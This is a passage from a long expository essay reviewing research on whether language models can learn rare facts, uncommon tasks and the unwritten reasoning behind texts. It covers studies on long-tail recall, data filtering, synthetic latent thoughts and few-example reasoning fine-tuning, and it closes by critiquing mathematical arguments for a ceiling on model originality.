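Facts are the easiest rare patterns to study, because a researcher can count how often each one appears. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more of these documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest ones competitively. Letting a model look things up helped with far fewer resources.

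By 2026 the largest models had mostly closed this gap in storage, at least for Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and measured storage separately from recall. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it finish the sentence or answer a question there. To test recall, they asked questions without the passage, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Storage improved greatly with model size. Among Google's small open Gemma 3 models, the 1-billion-parameter version failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

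Rarity now mostly affects recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with facts from the most visited fifth:

| | Rarely visited pages | Often visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from thinking first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

Thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, helped most with rare facts, even though questions about them need no chain of inference. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and a much smaller share of the facts it had not stored.

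The careful-writing example suggests that a model can produce a rare fact more easily in the context where the fact appeared in training than after a question that doesn't resemble that context. Thinking may help by letting the model write a more suitable context for itself. But developers favour even obscure Wikipedia pages, and other sites copy them, so the result does not show that models store an idea from a single neglected blog post. Items that occur exactly once, called monofacts, set separate mathematical limits. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), found that failures on specialized, cultural and time-dependent knowledge persisted even though average performance had risen.

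### Unlikely answers

Rarity can also affect tasks that need no stored facts. In *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked at tasks with exactly one right answer, where how likely the answer is as text should not matter. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was unlikely. On decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

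Uncommon versions of a task were harder too. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It decoded a sentence whose letters were shifted by 13 places, a code common online. When the same sentence was shifted by 12 places, a code more than a hundred times rarer online, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

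*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains this pattern with Bayes' rule. Roughly, a model's answer depends on both what the input implies and how likely each possible answer is as text. When the model interprets the input poorly, it produces a fluent sentence instead of the correct one. This is close to the fear that models can't think originally, because the model replaces an unusual answer with a familiar one.

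OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, was an early test of whether further training removes the effect. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to make it reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), McCoy and his colleagues found it much better than its predecessors at rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made alphabetical sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", sorting in reverse order was again noticeably harder than sorting forwards. For some rare tasks, o1 also used far more reasoning tokens to reach the same accuracy as on common ones.

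Today's reasoning models are much stronger than o1, so puzzles this small would probably reveal little about them. With o1, the gap between common and rare versions appeared only when the task was hard enough to cause mistakes, so the place to look for it in newer models is near the limit of their ability. Calderon and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, where thinking reduces the penalty for rarity but does not remove it.

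The experiments are weaker evidence about originality than they may appear. Many of McCoy's unlikely answers were jumbles of words, while new ideas, like Cantor's, are usually expressed in likely sentences. McCoy's uncommon tasks are a better comparison, because doing something new often requires carrying out a familiar kind of procedure in an unfamiliar way. o1 improved most on these tasks.

### Useless text, repetitive text and labels

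Large amounts of low-value text might also crowd out the valuable part. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this with invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts were in the training text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. With enough repetition, a model could store about 2 bits of this knowledge per parameter. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

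They then made seven-eighths of the training text useless. In one version, the useless text described people drawn from a pool of 100 million. Most of them appeared once or never, so the model had no chance of learning about them. In another, it described the same 1,000 people over and over. The table compares how much useful knowledge a model stored from each mix with how much it stored from useful text alone, when each useful fact appeared about 100 times.

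| Useless seven-eighths of the text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | 100 | 1/20 |
| Random people | 300 | 1/3 |
| Random people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Random people, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| Random people, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | same as without useless text |
| The same 1,000 people repeatedly | 100 | same as without useless text |

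The last row bears on formulaic writing. Highly repetitive text did no harm, presumably because a model learns it quickly and then has little left to gain from it. The harm came from text that was always new but not worth knowing, such as the serial numbers of random products. The FineWeb paper similarly found that pages unique on the web were often advertisements and lists of keywords. A million retellings of the same news story may waste computing time, but on this evidence they do not push rarer knowledge out of the model.

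The marker in the table was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The model was never told what the token meant, but it came to treat the text after it as worth learning. The marker serves the same purpose as the opening lines in the careful-writing example, but it identifies useful text perfectly, so the model can predict one way for that text and another way for the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could get the same effect by putting the website's name at the start of each page.

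Several groups have since tried this on real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports faster learning when documents begin with their web addresses, and suggests that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference there, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that with sufficiently detailed labels, training on 60 billion tokens could also match the 100-billion-token result. Adding a second kind of helpful label brought no further gain.

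Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, got larger improvements from quality labels. They had another language model rate documents from low to high on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and put the rating at the front of each document. A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with ratings on the mathematics and code, had an average benchmark score of 48.7, compared with 43.1 for the ordinary model. On school mathematics problems it scored 50.2, compared with 35.8. The ordinary model had the same choice of labels in its prompts at test time, so the gain came from training. Users of such a model can ask for the rare, good kind of text by writing its label, but they get what the rating model considered good, and originality was not one of the five criteria.

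Labels may matter less for very large models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of various sizes on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text and on filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with about 330 million parameters or more did better with raw text, given enough passes over the data, even when tested on predicting educational writing. Large models also tolerated added documents whose words were in random order, and eventually improved with most of these mixtures.

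The result is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models recovered most of their lost capacity with longer training. But it suggests that filters remove odd pages a large model could learn from. The practical effect is still small. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole web archive, unfiltered text would start to give better results than filtered text at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, far more than any developer has used in a training run. For now, developers filter and lose some unusual pages.

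### Can a predictor outdo the writers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If he is right, a model that learned every rare pattern perfectly would not necessarily be limited to the ability of the people who wrote the text.

His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer picks 101 and 103, multiplies them and puts 10,403 first. A reader who wants to predict the rest of the line has to find the factors of 10,403. With 300-digit primes, the writer can still multiply them quickly, but no one has published a practical way for the reader to factor the product.

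The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary case. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but to predict their numbers from the method, a model would need to know how that part of the world works, possibly better than the scientists did beforehand. Yudkowsky adds that people write many texts over hours or days, while a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Predicting someone's particular mistake can also take more skill than making it.

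The argument shows that the task does not limit a model to human ability. However good a model becomes, a better understanding of the world would lower its loss further. The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted by a commenter on the essay, placed the limit at everything the texts jointly imply, rather than at the ability of the most capable author. This removes one common reason to believe that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

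But training will not necessarily find an ability just because that ability would lower the loss. Several commenters made this point, and one saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever predict so well. Yudkowsky replied that he was only disputing the claim that training on human text cannot produce abilities that people lack, and was not claiming that models would reach them.

His examples differ in how strongly training would reward learning them. Guessing a digit at random gives a loss of about 3.3 bits. If one token in a billion were a digit of a prime factor in such a list, a perfect factoring method would lower the average loss by about 3 billionths of a bit. A half-working method would probably not lower it at all, so there would be no series of small improvements for training to follow. Reports of experiments are far more common, and a model that understands chemistry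 slightly better predicts them slightly better. If pretraining makes a model better than the people who wrote its data, this is much more likely to happen in predicting experiments than in factoring.

A model that had such an ability might not show it. Its task is to continue the text it is given, and if that text is an essay in which a weak student is about to make a mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake.

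## The thinking that written text leaves out

A model that learns to continue text learns to leave out what writers leave out, and most writers leave out the thinking behind what they publish. Holyoak's account of his poem is a rare exception. Mathematicians leave out this thinking by convention, and even a one-line proof can hide a good deal of it.

Take the claim that n⁴ + 4 is never a prime number when n is a whole number greater than 1. A textbook might prove it like this:

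n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² = (n² − 2n + 2)(n² + 2n + 2), and both factors are greater than 1 when n > 1.

A student who has to find this proof may take an indirect route. She tries small numbers and finds that 2 gives 20, 3 gives 85 and 4 gives 260. Even numbers always give an even result, so those cases are done. Odd numbers seem to give multiples of 5, and she proves that they do unless n is itself a multiple of 5. For n = 5 she gets 629, which is 17 × 37. She hopes that 17 or 37 will divide the next case too, but n = 15 gives 50,629, and neither does. She gives up on finding a fixed divisor, looks at 17 and 37 again, and notices that they are 27 − 10 and 27 + 10. With n = 5, 27 is n² + 2 and 10 is 2n. She multiplies out the general version and finds that it works for every n, including the cases she had already dealt with, so she deletes her earlier work and writes a one-line proof.

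The number 629 doesn't appear in that line, so a reader or a model would not expect the (2n)². Suppose that a model gives this step a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the bare claim, and 1 in 2 after a remark about 27 and 10. The loss on the step is then about 10 bits without the remark and 1 bit with it. These figures are only for illustration. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text more generally as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and suggest that this may be why models need so much more text than people do.

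### Checking, giving up and working backwards

If writers always deleted their workings, a base model would have nowhere to learn how to work. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four habits of good problem solvers, both in models and in the text that models learn from:

- Verification is checking a result, as the student did when she multiplied out the general version.
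- Backtracking is openly dropping an approach that fails, such as the search for a fixed divisor.
- Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller ones, such as disposing of the even numbers first.
- Backward chaining is reasoning from the goal to the starting point. Someone who has to reach 75 by multiplication might begin by asking which numbers divide 75.

Their test was Countdown, a game in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game takes little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

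Gandhi and colleagues took two small base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and trained both with identical reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Both were poor at the game at first. About 30 steps into the 250-step training, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% correct, compared with about 30% for Llama.

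The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count the four habits in the two models' answers. Before the training, Qwen showed far more of all four than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does now and then in a successful attempt. Llama almost never did these things, so there was little to strengthen.

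To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, solve Countdown games using only the habits they specified, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved during the reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen or more. When the reasoning in the examples was blank or was meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. The blank examples even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had.

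Claude got some of the games wrong, and the researchers also made a set of examples that contained only wrong solutions. These worked as well as the correct ones, so Llama was evidently learning a way of working from the examples.

They then looked for the habits in human text, using another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to examine 200,000 randomly sampled documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there, where one would expect to see people solving problems. The researchers did not examine the general web.

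Their last experiment made the habits more common in the pretraining text. They picked out documents that showed the habits, rewrote them as questions with first-person thinking and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. This text came to 8.3 million tokens, or roughly one token for every 1.8 million in FineWeb. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on the same amount of mathematical text in the same format but from documents that showed few of the habits, improved little.

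This is strong evidence that a small amount of the right text is enough, but weaker evidence that human pages already contain that text. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote all the documents, with instructions to make sure the habits appeared in the habit-rich set and no such instructions for the control set. Some of the checking and backtracking in the habit-rich set's 8.3 million tokens may therefore have come from Qwen rather than the human pages.

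The study also covers only one game and two main models, both small by 2026 standards, and it relies on a model to count the habits. Such a count finds places where the text announces a check, but the useful reasoning may happen elsewhere. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports research in which models rarely changed their conclusions after reflecting on them. Qwen, by contrast, kept searching as its training went on, but its text showed less of the search. Early in training, it would remark that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high. Later it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until it hit the target.

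### Writing the missing thoughts back in

Since few pages record the thinking behind them, Ruan and colleagues tried to reconstruct it. They call the visible text X and the unrecorded reasoning, or latent thought, Z. The probability of getting both is

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z),

which is the probability that someone has the thought, times the probability of the text given that thought. In the student's case, Z is her remark about 27 and 10, and X is the published line. An ordinary language model sees only X and has to learn p(X), which is the sum of p(Z) × p(X | Z) over every thought that could have led to the text. Ruan and colleagues' model learns from Z and X together, so the thoughts have to come from somewhere.

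The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write out the thinking missing from mathematical web pages. They cut the pages into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, the model received the preceding text and wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead a writer to the chunk. Special markers separated these thoughts from the original text. Each thought was placed before or after its chunk at random, with equal probability. Putting it before trains a model to think and then write, while putting it after trains a model to infer the thinking from the writing. Otherwise the training was ordinary next-token prediction.

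Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of web text, to which GPT-4o-mini had added about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts. They compared this with several other uses of the same amount of training, 8 billion tokens in all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

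| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web text without repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the 480 million | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The 480 million tokens with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The jump from 5.7% to 25.4% overstates how much the thoughts helped, because the model scored 5.7% after training on the same pages about 16 times. A better comparison is the 11.2% it reached when trained on fresh pages instead. With the thoughts, it learned more from 480 million tokens of web text than from nearly 17 times as much without them.

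GPT-4o-mini is also much better at math than TinyLlama, and some of its knowledge must have come through in whatever it wrote. The paraphrases help separate the effects. When GPT-4o-mini only reworded the pages, TinyLlama did about as well as with fresh text. Adding reasoning steps to the paraphrases raised its MATH score by another 8 points, though a weaker model than GPT-4o-mini might not have been able to write those steps. Keeping the original text and setting GPT-4o-mini's thoughts apart from it added the last 6 points. When the researchers stopped TinyLlama from using its thought markers during the test, its score fell back to 20.3%, so most of those 6 points depended on thinking in the format it had learned.

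Ruan and colleagues then tried to do without the stronger model, in a loop that works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts for 240 million tokens of text, and TinyLlama trains on them to learn what a thought looks like.
2. TinyLlama itself writes four candidate thoughts for every chunk of a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens.
3. Each candidate gets a weight, w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), where q(Z | X) is the probability that the model would write that thought after seeing the text. The weight is high for a simple thought that makes the text easy to predict, and low for one that is too obvious. A random draw, in proportion to the weights, picks one of the four.
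4. A fresh copy of the original TinyLlama trains on the collection with the chosen thoughts. It becomes the thought-writer for the next round.

Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, or for four when the researchers fine-tuned the model on practice problems before testing it. These models clearly beat others trained on the same pages without thoughts, even when the others used the same amount of computing. Drawing more candidates per chunk also helped. The web pages stayed the same and GPT-4o-mini had no part in the later rounds, so the gains between rounds came from TinyLlama's own thoughts. This is the study's best evidence that a model can get more out of human text by working out the thinking behind it, although TinyLlama still needed GPT-4o-mini's examples to get started.

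The loop lowered scores on GSM8K from round to round when the researchers tested the models without fine-tuning, though the scores stayed above those of the models trained on raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text damaged the models' understanding of ordinary language, which word problems require.

Their thoughts improved test scores but did not lower the loss on the web text itself. In March 2026, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* that thoughts can lower that loss too. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of general web pages. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote passages explaining how each part of a page leads to the next, and they inserted up to 32 of these into each page, turning it into one very long document. The loss on ordinary web pages with no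 thoughts in them fell by as much as they would expect from 1.80 times as much real text.

Training on ordinary paraphrases by the same model was worth 1.48 times as much text, and training on paraphrases joined end to end into long documents was worth 1.64 times as much. So the thoughts added something, but a good part of the gain came from seeing the same content in several forms. Again, the model that wrote the text was stronger than the model trained on it. Kim and colleagues argue that this difference does not explain everything, since the gains grew when they trained a model five times larger. If the small model had only been catching up with the stronger model, we would expect a larger one to gain less.

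Neither study recovers the kind of thinking that the student did. GPT-4o-mini was told to supply missing knowledge and derivations, and its published examples are tidy explanations. For n⁴ + 4, it would probably explain why a difference of squares is useful, but it could not recover 17, 37 or the search for a fixed divisor. Gandhi and colleagues' priming examples did contain dead ends, but a model had invented them.

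### Pages that show a method

A page can show how to use a method without explaining how its author discovered it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found signs that models learn a lot from such pages. They asked two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the same number of questions: 40 factual and 40 reasoning. A factual question might be how tall the highest mountain is. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

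The researchers wanted to know which pretraining documents had helped produce each answer. Removing documents one at a time and retraining the model would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had slightly more weight in training. They ranked 5 million documents this way for every question.

The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure on them.

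The documents that mattered for reasoning tended to contain methods rather than answers. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the researchers found a document among the 100 most influential that showed how to calculate a slope, for example a short program that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. A document that mattered for one slope question also tended to matter for others with different numbers, and individual documents mattered less than they did for factual questions. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the influence rankings about ten times as often as their share of the data would predict.

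The 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, which could contain the answers they failed to find. They think this is unlikely because many intermediate answers were in the sample but had little influence, and because questions that only looked like reasoning questions mostly did not share influential documents.

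If they are right, the models did more than look up stored answers, and they learned to calculate from explanations written by thousands of people. That is easier than what the student did, because someone had already written down the formula for a slope and the questions only required using it with new numbers.

### A thousand examples, or two tokens

By 2025 several groups had found that a model with ordinary knowledge could learn to produce long, careful-looking reasoning from a few worked examples. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 difficult problems from tens of millions and paired each with a long solution containing frequent self-checks. They used these examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through some post-training. On the main test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which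 has 30 problems for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%.

The same model did worse, scoring 6.5%, after training on 100,000 ordinary solutions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the reasoning in those solutions. In a separate test that used the same 500 problems throughout, training on solutions with clear steps and thorough checking led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on bare lists of steps. A model trained on finished solutions learns to write them, which is a poor way to approach a problem it doesn't know how to solve.

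In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did much the same with 1,000 questions and the reasoning Google's Gemini wrote to answer them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, and the AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. (The starting score differs from Ye and colleagues' because they tested the model differently.) Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions were correct, which is consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' result that wrong solutions can teach good habits.

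Muennighoff and colleagues also found a crude way to make the model think longer. Whenever it was about to stop, they replaced its stop marker with the word "Wait". When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", the model first counted two, then reread the word after the "Wait" and found three. The method raised the model's AIME score to 56.7%, but the gains levelled off after about six interruptions, and too many sent the model into repetitive loops.

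Twenty-six minutes of training seems too short to teach competition mathematics from scratch. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the 1,000-example result that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This earlier model has the same size and design, but its pretraining used less high-quality mathematical text and code. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on 500 problems from MATH, compared with 94.8%. The examples were identical, so the difference must come mostly from what each model had learned before it saw them.

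Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, improved a base model's accuracy without giving it examples or changing the model. They used Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have published its training data, and fixed the first two tokens of its answers. One was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the other was the word "Okay". Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Like the unusual thinker's notebook pages in the earlier example, the two tokens were evidence about what kind of text would follow.

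The text turned out to be machine-written. The developers of Olmo-3 added a stage called mid-training between the main pretraining and post-training, and its data included reasoning that other models had produced. Of these passages, 83% began with "Okay". To test whether the link came from the data, Wang and colleagues changed "okay" to "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training data and retrained the model from an earlier point. When answers started with "Chicken", the model trained on the unedited data had 2.4% accuracy, and on one problem it made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data had 37.2% accuracy, about as good as with "Okay".

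"Wait" has a similar history in the same model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found that Olmo-3 wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining and 4 times after mid-training. They also found that 13 of 14 models whose bases hardly used the word began using it after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone almost never produced it but raised accuracy a great deal, so a model can get better at mathematics without writing "wait". According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), backtracking and verification already exist in base models, and earlier work suggests that training mainly teaches models when to use them.

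These results make it less clear that human writing alone contains enough thinking. Gemini wrote the examples for *s1*, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of those for *LIMO*. Reinforcement learning had already shaped how DeepSeek-R1 works through problems, so its examples passed on more than what people had written on the web. A "base" model may also have learned from similar passages if its pretraining included recent web pages or synthetic data.

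Human text still seems to account for a good part of the ability. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" already helped Olmo-3 before mid-training. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in more than 420,000 tokens from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which both example-based studies built on. That suggests its training data contained little of this kind of machine reasoning, though it may have included some phrased differently. Yet fewer than a thousand examples were enough to bring out long reasoning in the model.

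Individual pages do largely leave out the thinking behind them. Whether the whole collection leaves out too much depends on how much thinking a model needs to see. Even in mathematical web pages, open checking and backtracking are uncommon, but explanations of methods are plentiful. A small model improved greatly with 8.3 million tokens of the right kind. If people's workings made up only one token in 100,000 of FineWeb, the dataset would contain about 18 times that many tokens of them, though a model would still have to pick them out from the rest.

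Most of these experiments tested mathematics or code, where questions have right answers and it is easy to see whether a change in training has helped. None tested creative writing, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open which habits matter there. A poet's equivalent of backtracking might be dropping "drifter" because it rhymes too obviously with "sifter", and learning to backtrack on Countdown gives a model no practice at noticing obvious rhymes.

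## Mathematical arguments about a ceiling on novelty

The experiments on missing thoughts show what particular models learned from particular text. Some writers have argued more generally that every language model must stay close to its training data or that its originality has a fixed maximum. Two of the best-known of these arguments fail. Several theorems do hold, and they concern how much a model can write beyond its examples without also writing falsehoods.

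### Low loss and copying

The simplest argument for a ceiling is that training lowers the loss on the training text, and a model that has memorized the text gets the lowest loss but can only repeat it. The forum post *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* argues against the popular version, that models "can only remix material from their own training set".

A strict form of this is true of some image generators. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and they make new pictures by starting from noise. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) gives the formula for the model with the lowest possible loss on a finite set of training pictures. In this model, every training picture pulls the noisy image toward itself with a strength that depends on the distance, and the image ends up as a copy of one of them. So any creativity in a real diffusion model must come from its failure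 to reach this optimum. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proves a similar result for diffusion models that work on tokens.

A language model with the lowest possible loss on its training text alone would also be a copier. But the earlier discussion of loss used a different target, and the best model there matched what people write in general. Suppose people write only three-word sentences made from ten names, ten verbs and ten objects, such as "Ana sells boats", and all 1,000 sentences are equally common. If someone collects 200 sentences at random, the chance that the next sentence anyone writes is missing from the collection is (999/1,000)²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

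One model memorizes the collection, which contains about 181 different sentences, and gives every other sentence a probability of zero. Its loss is about 7.5 bits per sentence on the collection and infinite on any new sentence. Another model has learned the pattern and gives each of the 1,000 sentences a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss is about 10 bits on any of them. That is worse than the first model's loss on the collection, but it is the lowest possible loss on what people will write next, and 82% of the sentences the second model produces are absent from its training data.

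Developers test models on text they held back from training, so they would notice if a model only copied its training text. Large models are also too small to store all of that text. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 trillion bits, while FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would need 15 trillion bits even at one bit each. But a generative model trained on very few examples does memorize them, according to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026).

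Real language models both memorize and generalize to some extent. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites research that got large models to reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and an analysis showing that one network can memorize facts and learn general rules at the same time. It also points out that rewarding a model for matching its training data doesn't specify how the model should handle anything else. Low loss therefore doesn't rule out new sentences, but a sentence such as "Ana sells boats" can be new to the model without being interesting or creative.

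### A cap of 0.25

In 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published an argument in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour* for a numerical ceiling on the novelty of language models' output. His employer, the University of South Australia (2025), announced that language models would never rival the originality of the most creative people.

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the reasoning. Cropley starts from the usual definition, close to Boden's, that a creative product is both effective and original. After "The cat sat on the", a model is likely to choose "mat". The word is effective because it fits, but it is also the most expected one. "Growling cloud" would be novel and make no sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness, using a straight-line approximation, and multiplies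 the two. If p is the effectiveness of a continuation, which depends on how probable the model finds it, then

creativity = p × (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Cropley placed this maximum on a scale of human creativity, at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work.

The arithmetic is right, but the cap comes entirely from the assumption that effectiveness and novelty add up to 1, because two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. The same cap would apply to a human novelist whose words were scored this way.

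The assumption also describes language models poorly. If a model spreads its probability evenly over a dozen colours after "My favourite colour is", each colour gets about 0.08. The formula would then rate all twelve as ineffective, although they are all good answers. A word can be improbable because it doesn't fit or because many other words fit just as well, and p doesn't distinguish the two.

The formula also gives different answers depending on how much text it is applied to. Take a phrase of ten words, each of which had a probability of 1/2 at its place in the phrase. Every word scores the maximum of 0.25. The phrase as a whole has a probability of

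(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

which gives it a score of about 0.001. A passage of a hundred such words has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so it is almost certain that nobody has written it before, even though no single word in it is surprising. On the other hand, an email to a plumber may be just as improbable as a whole, and it isn't creative. How unlikely the words are is a bad guide to how original the work is, in both directions.

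A further problem is that a step's probability depends on its context. In the proof about n⁴ + 4, the same step was improbable after the bare claim but likely after the student's remark. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach an unexpected conclusion through a series of steps that are each fairly likely.

Dolan reports some of these limitations. The straight-line relation is a simplification, and the analysis assumes that the model either always takes the most probable token or samples in a simple way. The worry about expected text would be reasonable for a model that always took the most probable token. Cropley also cites studies in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. These studies cover only the models tested, so they cannot show that no language model will ever do better. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile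 with a permanent limit at the amateur level.

### New strings from examples alone

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked the more basic question of whether a program that sees only examples can reliably produce new ones that are correct. They define a "language" as any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences under some grammar. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually showing all of them. After each string, the program must produce a string that belongs to the language and that the opponent has not shown yet, without ever being told whether it is right.

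Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidate sets are "all whole numbers from a upwards", for every whole number a, including negative ones, and "all whole numbers". The opponent has shown −3 to 10. The set might start at −3 or any lower number, or it might have no starting point. A player who had to name the set could be wrong forever. If she says "all whole numbers", the set may really start at −3. If she says it starts at −3, the opponent may show −4 next, then −5, and so on without end. A player who only has to produce a new member can say 11 and then 12, because every candidate that fits the examples contains them.

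Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that it is impossible in general to identify an unknown language from example strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it is always possible to generate new strings from the language if it belongs to a countable list of infinite candidate languages. Their algorithm makes at most a finite number of mistakes and then produces only new, correct strings. The proof needs no assumption about how often strings occur. However, the algorithm must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, which is easy for sets of numbers and much harder for a language like "all true statements about chemistry".

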